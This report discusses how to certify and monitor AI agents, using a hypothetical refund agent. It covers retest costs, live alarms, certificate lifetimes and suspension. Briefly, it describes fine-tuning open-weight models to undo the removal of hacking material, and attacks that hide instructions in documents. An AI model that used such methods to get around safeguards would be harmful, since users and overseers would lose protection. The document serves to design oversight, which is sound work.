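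Whether the email tool needs a new assessment depends on how much it can do. If it could only send a fixed receipt to the address on the order, a partial retest would be enough. The firm might then choose the narrower tool because it is cheaper to certify, which would be a good outcome.

An approved change plan can speed up some of these decisions. The plan could let the firm release a reworded prompt as soon as an independent laboratory reports a pass, without a new decision by the certification body. It could also reserve the attackers' time in advance for a new model version, but it should not reduce the testing.

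### What a partial retest costs

After rewording the prompt, the firm wants to know whether the agent now makes more false statements about the returns policy. If the old rate was 1%, how many conversations would it take to notice a rise to 2%? The usual formula for the number of tests of each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a rise of this size. Here

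*n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The comparison therefore takes about 4,600 conversations. If each one costs $0.10 to run and takes a person paid $40 an hour three minutes to read, the cost is $2.10 per conversation, or about $9,700 in total. These prices are invented, but in practice reading the conversations will probably cost more than running them. Testing the old version beforehand saves time and avoids the risk that the developer retires its model before the comparison can be run.

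Repeating the certificate's test is much cheaper, at about $1,800 for 850 conversations. The test allows 10 failures. An agent whose failure rate had risen to 2% would fail the test about 95% of the time, but an agent still at 1% would also fail about 24% of the time.

The scheme could therefore start with the short test and run the long comparison, on new conversations, only if the agent fails. It has to specify both stages in advance. If the rewording did no harm, the average cost would be about $4,100. The chance of detecting a real rise to 2% would drop to about 76%, because the agent would have to fail both tests.

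Wrong payments are rarer, so more tests are needed to detect an increase, about 23,500 conversations with each version for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. But a program can check the payments, so at $0.10 per conversation the whole comparison costs about $4,700.

No affordable test will catch very small rises in the failure rate. The assessors would need about 43,000 conversations with each version to detect an increase from 1% to 1.2%, and five such increases would double the rate. IPA, the agency that runs Japan's Common Criteria scheme, asks developers to check the total change since the originally certified version as well as the latest change. The refund agent's scheme should do the same, using saved results from the certified version.

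### Models that anyone can alter

All these rules assume that somebody controls the product and reports changes to it, which nobody does for a model whose weights are public. A certification body can withdraw its certificate, but altered copies will keep working.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a current example. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. The weights became public on 4 November, as Raschka (December 2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

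A certificate could state that a particular set of model files scored 81% on a named test. It could include a hash of the files so that anyone could check that a copy was exact. The result would hold for that copy on any computer, if it was run with the same settings. The certificate would not cover filters that Moonshot runs on its own service, because they don't come with the weights.

Many altered copies are harmless. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. The compressed files have a different hash and may behave slightly differently, so they need at least a partial retest. The developer could have the most popular compressed versions tested and listed on the original certificate.

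For copies that somebody alters on purpose, the certificate can only include the results of assessors' own attempts to alter the model in the same way. Assessors could fine-tune a copy on hacking material with a fixed budget, say $10,000, and publish its new score next to the original. If Kimi's score quickly returned to 90.5%, the removal would have provided very little protection. Even if the score stayed at 81%, the model would be far better at hacking than its predecessor, so it might not qualify under a scheme with an absolute limit on hacking ability.

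There is some evidence that removing material from training can have a lasting effect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models trained without dangerous biology texts resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. But the models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. It is also unclear whether the method would work as well for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skills that developers want to keep.

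EU law places few duties on people who make altered copies of a model. Those who exceed the compute threshold have a provider's duties for their modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that they must also notify the Commission if the original model has systemic risk. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the people most likely to make a model dangerous will usually stay below the threshold. The certificate should therefore state that it covers no altered copies except those it lists.

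If the refund agent used an open model, the software firm could also run a certified copy on its own servers and check the hash every morning to confirm that the weights had not changed. It would not have that certainty if it rented the same model from a hosting company.

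## Checking the system between assessments

Between full assessments, surveillance has to catch changes in what shoppers ask the refund agent, errors from the order lookup, and tricks that thieves have found but nobody has tested. A matching hash would not reveal any of these problems.

The 2024 ISO/IEC draft offers little help because its clause on surveillance is a stub that names two forms, "static/periodic" and "dynamic/continuous". Elsewhere, the draft notes that continuous assessment is not new, because some schemes already test products during production or while people use them.

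### The procedure

Surveillance starts with the certificate holder, which usually learns of a problem first. UL Solutions requires the holder to report promptly if it warns a government agency about a possible hazard, if the product stops meeting its description or the requirements, or if the holder learns that the product could seriously endanger users. The holder must also keep a record of every complaint, and UL Solutions can inspect its premises without notice. "Promptly" leaves room for delay, so a scheme for the refund agent could require the holder to report a successful attack within one working day and any payment above the $200 limit within one hour.

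Assessors then repeat tests at fixed intervals and after a trigger, such as an alarm or a new version of the model. Every three months, they could run 4,740 new conversations to look for wrong payments. At $0.10 per conversation, this would cost about $470. Attack campaigns cost far more. Running eight new ones a quarter would give 32 in a year, slightly more than the 29 used for the original certificate, but assessors can combine the results only if the agent has stayed the same.

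The certification body decides what the findings mean for the certificate. Ampcus Cyber's *Certification Decision Outcomes*, from a company that certifies management systems, describes suspension for major failures that the holder has not resolved and withdrawal for serious or persistent ones. A suspended holder can get its certificate back after further checks. The certification body can also narrow a certificate when the problem affects only part of the product:

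| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The quarterly tests pass and no alarm goes off | Continue |
| All the wrong payments went to gift cards, and the payment software now blocks gift-card refunds | Narrow to refunds to the original card |
| Wrong payments pass the alarm limit and nobody knows why | Suspend until the firm finds the cause and the agent passes a retest |
| The firm hid a change of model or falsified its logs | Withdraw |

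### Fixed tests and live monitoring

A quarterly test has known right answers and can include skilled attackers, but assessors don't look again until the next one. If the agent's rate of wrong payments rose to 0.2% the day after a test, it would make about 180 wrong payments before the next test.

Live monitoring can shorten that delay, and it covers about 91,000 refunds a quarter, compared with 4,740 test conversations. It can reveal *drift*, a gradual change in how the agent behaves or in what people ask it. For example, the share of cases the agent hands to clerks might rise slowly after the model's developer makes an unannounced change. Blocked payments can reveal an attack in progress, and tool errors can show that a supplier has changed the order lookup.

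But live data contain only what shoppers happened to do and what somebody noticed. A shopper who receives too much money is unlikely to complain, and many who receive too little will give up. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 20 refunds a day and one shopper in ten complains. Each week, 140 shoppers would lose money, but the retailer would get only 14 extra complaints, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. People can catch this by reading a random sample of conversations. If the agent handles 1,000 conversations a day, a weekly sample of 100 would include at least one wrong refusal 87% of the time.

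Rare harms are even harder to detect. If checks found no wrong payments in a quarter, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one in 30,000, but only for ordinary use and only if the checks catch every wrong payment. It would not show how the system responds to an attack that nobody had tried. A scheme therefore needs live monitoring to catch sudden changes and fixed tests to look for failures that ordinary use rarely triggers.

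Assessors also need to know that the data are genuine. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports a whistleblower's accusation that Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security. The whistleblower also accused Delve of sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. The allegations don't concern AI certificates, but a firm that supplies its own monitoring data could also fabricate it. The certification body should take its counts directly from the payment software and sometimes plant a fake payment error in the records to see whether the firm reports it.

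### Four alarms for the refund agent

A count that averages *m* in a given period will typically vary by about √*m* if the events are independent, so a reasonable alarm limit is

limit = *m* + 3√*m*

For wrong payments, *m* should be the most the certificate allows, which is 0.1% of the 1,000 daily refunds, or seven a week. The limit is then 7 + 3√7 ≈ 14.9, so the fifteenth wrong payment in a week sets off the alarm. The other averages in the table are invented. In practice they would come from the agent's first month of use, after assessors had checked that the month was normal.

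| Measurement | Average | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments, from customers' reports and a nightly comparison of every refund with the order and returns records | 7 a week | 15 in a week | Clerks take over refunds, and assessors retest the agent |
| Payments that the payment software blocks | 20 a day | 34 in a day | The firm reads the conversations that day for signs of an attack |
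| Complaints about the agent | 70 a week | 96 in a week | Assessors read 100 recent conversations |
| Failed calls to either tool | 10 a day | 20 in a day | Engineers check whether the tool or the model has changed |

With these limits, the retailer should expect two or three false alarms a year. If the rate of wrong payments doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the alarm would have a 43% chance of going off in any week and about a 90% chance within four weeks. In those four weeks, the agent might make 56 wrong payments, worth up to $11,200. A lower limit would catch the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

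The first alarm is too slow to stop a thief who could use a working trick 15 times in an hour, so the agent still needs a daily cap on refunds. A day with no blocked payments should also raise an alarm, because the log has probably failed.

### How long a certificate should last

AIUC-1 certificates are valid for 12 months and UL Solutions certificates for three years. AI changes a great deal over either period. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued for *t* months, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6).

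The exact doubling time matters a lot over three years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the evaluator METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The last column of the table applies a 10% change in each direction:

| Period | Growth in time horizons | Range |
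|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| One year | 10-fold | 8 to 13 |
| Three years | 1,000-fold | 550 to 2,200 |

The three-year figure is an extrapolation that nobody could test today. Public models have reached tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, so a thousandfold increase would mean tasks that take about 13 years of full-time work.

This growth does not directly affect a certificate for one fixed version. The version's weights stay the same, so the release of newer models will not cause the refund agent to make ten times as many wrong payments, or a tenth as many.

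Time horizons are also a poor measure of refund work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. The refund agent has to avoid wrong payments 99.9% of the time, but METR does not report even the length of task that models complete 99% of the time, because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

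A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that real work is messier than METR's tasks. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

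Still, the evidence behind a certificate can go out of date while the product stays the same. The results of attack campaigns will go out of date fastest, because a thief next December will have much better models for planning an attack than the testers had in January. Developers may also find ways to make the same weights more capable, for instance by connecting better tools, which matters if a certificate depends on the model being unable to do something dangerous. And the software firm will probably want a newer model within a year, if the developer hasn't already retired the old one, so a three-year certificate for a single version would often last longer than the version is in use.

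A single expiry date therefore suits the evidence badly. The scheme could set one for each kind:

| Evidence | Valid for |
|---|---|
| Attack campaigns against the agent | Three months |
| Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities | Six months |
| Failure rates in ordinary use | One year, if the version and its use stay the same |
| Audit of the firm's processes | Three years, with a check every year |

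The certificate would lapse as soon as any required evidence expired. How long each kind of evidence stays valid is a matter of judgment, but the periods chosen make checks most frequent where conditions change fastest.

Yearly checks are reasonable for processes because a procedure for approving new models can outlast several models. A certificate from Auditdata (2026), a Danish company, shows the usual timetable under ISO/IEC 42001. The last on-site audit was on 2 April 2026, the certification body made its decision a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027.

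### Revising the standard

The requirements also go out of date. AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter, which Sensiba attributes to new AI capabilities, research and real incidents. Formal standards develop far more slowly. ISO and IEC took 26 months to go from the June 2024 working draft to the draft for public comment, long enough for eight quarterly revisions. The EU's first AI standard took more than three years from request to citation.

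Slow revision gives national standards bodies time to object and lets suppliers know well in advance what they will have to meet. A small firm could struggle to read a new text every quarter, let alone comment on it. The owner can still replace the attacks every quarter without changing the text, since the requirement would still be to withstand 29 campaigns.

If UL Solutions revises its requirements, it decides when existing holders must stop using their certificates and tells them in writing. It may offer holders another assessment so they can keep their certificates. This lets the company act quickly on a newly discovered danger, but the service terms set no minimum notice period, even for a firm that paid for a three-year certificate.

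A more predictable rule would apply the new text to new applicants after three months and to existing holders at their next yearly assessment. If criminals were already using a weakness that the revision addresses, holders might get only 30 days to comply. The public register should show which text applied.

Some revisions will require new tests. Suppose the scheme owner cuts the limit on wrong payments from 0.1% to 0.05%. The refund agent's original result, at most one failure in 4,740 conversations, isn't enough to show that it meets the lower limit. To show that, the agent would need at most one failure in about 9,500 conversations.

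The scheme owner might also go out of business, since some owners, including AIUC, are startups. Its certificates could then stay in use with nobody carrying out surveillance. The 2024 ISO/IEC draft has a heading for ending a scheme or transferring its ownership, but no text under it. A scheme should name a successor in advance, or make certificates lapse if the next test doesn't take place.

### Suspension, withdrawal and public registers

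The holder must stop advertising a certificate that has been temporarily suspended or permanently withdrawn. UL Solutions can withdraw a certificate if the holder fails a surveillance audit, misuses the mark or obstructs the scheme.

An organisation may keep displaying a mark after it has been banned from using it. *False Claims of Accreditation*, a list from the American accreditation body IAS, includes an organisation that was still displaying the IAS mark after IAS cancelled its accreditation in October 2019. Buyers therefore need a register they can check themselves. Palindrome Technologies, a certification body, allows holders to use its marks only while its public directory shows the certificate in good standing.

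Registers for AI products already exist. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, for example, has an AIUC-1 entry for a product that coaches sales staff, and shows that Alpharun has been listed since 21 July 2025. A listing date doesn't show whether a product passed its latest quarterly test, and *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to ask for evidence of that test.

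The refund agent's entry should include the certified release, the scope statement, the date of the last test it passed, the deadline for the next one and the certificate's current status. Suspended and withdrawn certificates should stay on the register with an explanation. ANAB, another American accreditation body, publishes dates and reasons when it suspends a certification body's accreditation, but many of the reasons are just "Voluntary". A retailer deciding whether to switch off an agent needs more detail than that.

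The software firm should also tell the retailer about a suspension the same day, rather than leaving it to find out from the register. The firm should explain which functions are affected and help the retailer move refunds to clerks.

There is no public report of a certification body suspending or withdrawing an AI certificate. In the nearest case, ANAB records that the American arm of DNV, a certification company, applied in February 2024 for accreditation to certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001 and voluntarily withdrew the application that November. Certification bodies' own registers may contain cases that nobody has publicised. The schemes are also young, and a holder in difficulty can let its certificate expire quietly. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that certified systems work well, and the procedures for suspension remain largely untried.

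### When a widely used model loses its certificate

Those procedures would be under most strain if hundreds of applications used the certified model. Ordinary certification has faced a similar problem. Gulf News' *ISO racket* recounts how a Dubai company sold a quality-management certificate to undercover journalists. The Dubai Accreditation Centre withdrew the company's accreditation, which left nearly 1,500 certificates in doubt, including any that honest firms had earned.

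Retailers could lose all their refund agents overnight if the certification body took the simple step of suspending every application that uses the model. That risk might make the body hesitate to withdraw the model's certificate, even if the evidence justified it. Leaving every application's certificate in place would be just as bad if the fault affected the applications.

What happens to each application should depend on why the model was withdrawn. If the model had become too useful to people planning biological attacks, the refund agent's results on payments would still hold, and its register entry could carry a warning while the firm looked for another model. If the developer had secretly replaced the weights, every result that depended on the model's behaviour would be in doubt, so the certifier should suspend the agent's certificate until the agent passed new tests. If testers had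 found a new way to hide instructions in documents, the response would depend on the software around the model. An agent whose payment software requires the shopper to press a button could keep running while assessors tried the new attack on it.

Laboratories could not retest every application at once. If 500 certified applications used the model and ten laboratories could each retest one a week, retesting them all would take 50 weeks. The certification body should start with the applications that could do the most damage, and suspend any that can't operate safely while they wait.

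The software firm could prepare by having the refund agent assessed with a second model from a different developer. That would nearly double the cost of testing the agent's behaviour, and surveillance would have to cover both versions. But if the first model lost its certificate, the firm could switch to the second the same day, without waiting for a laboratory to assess a replacement.
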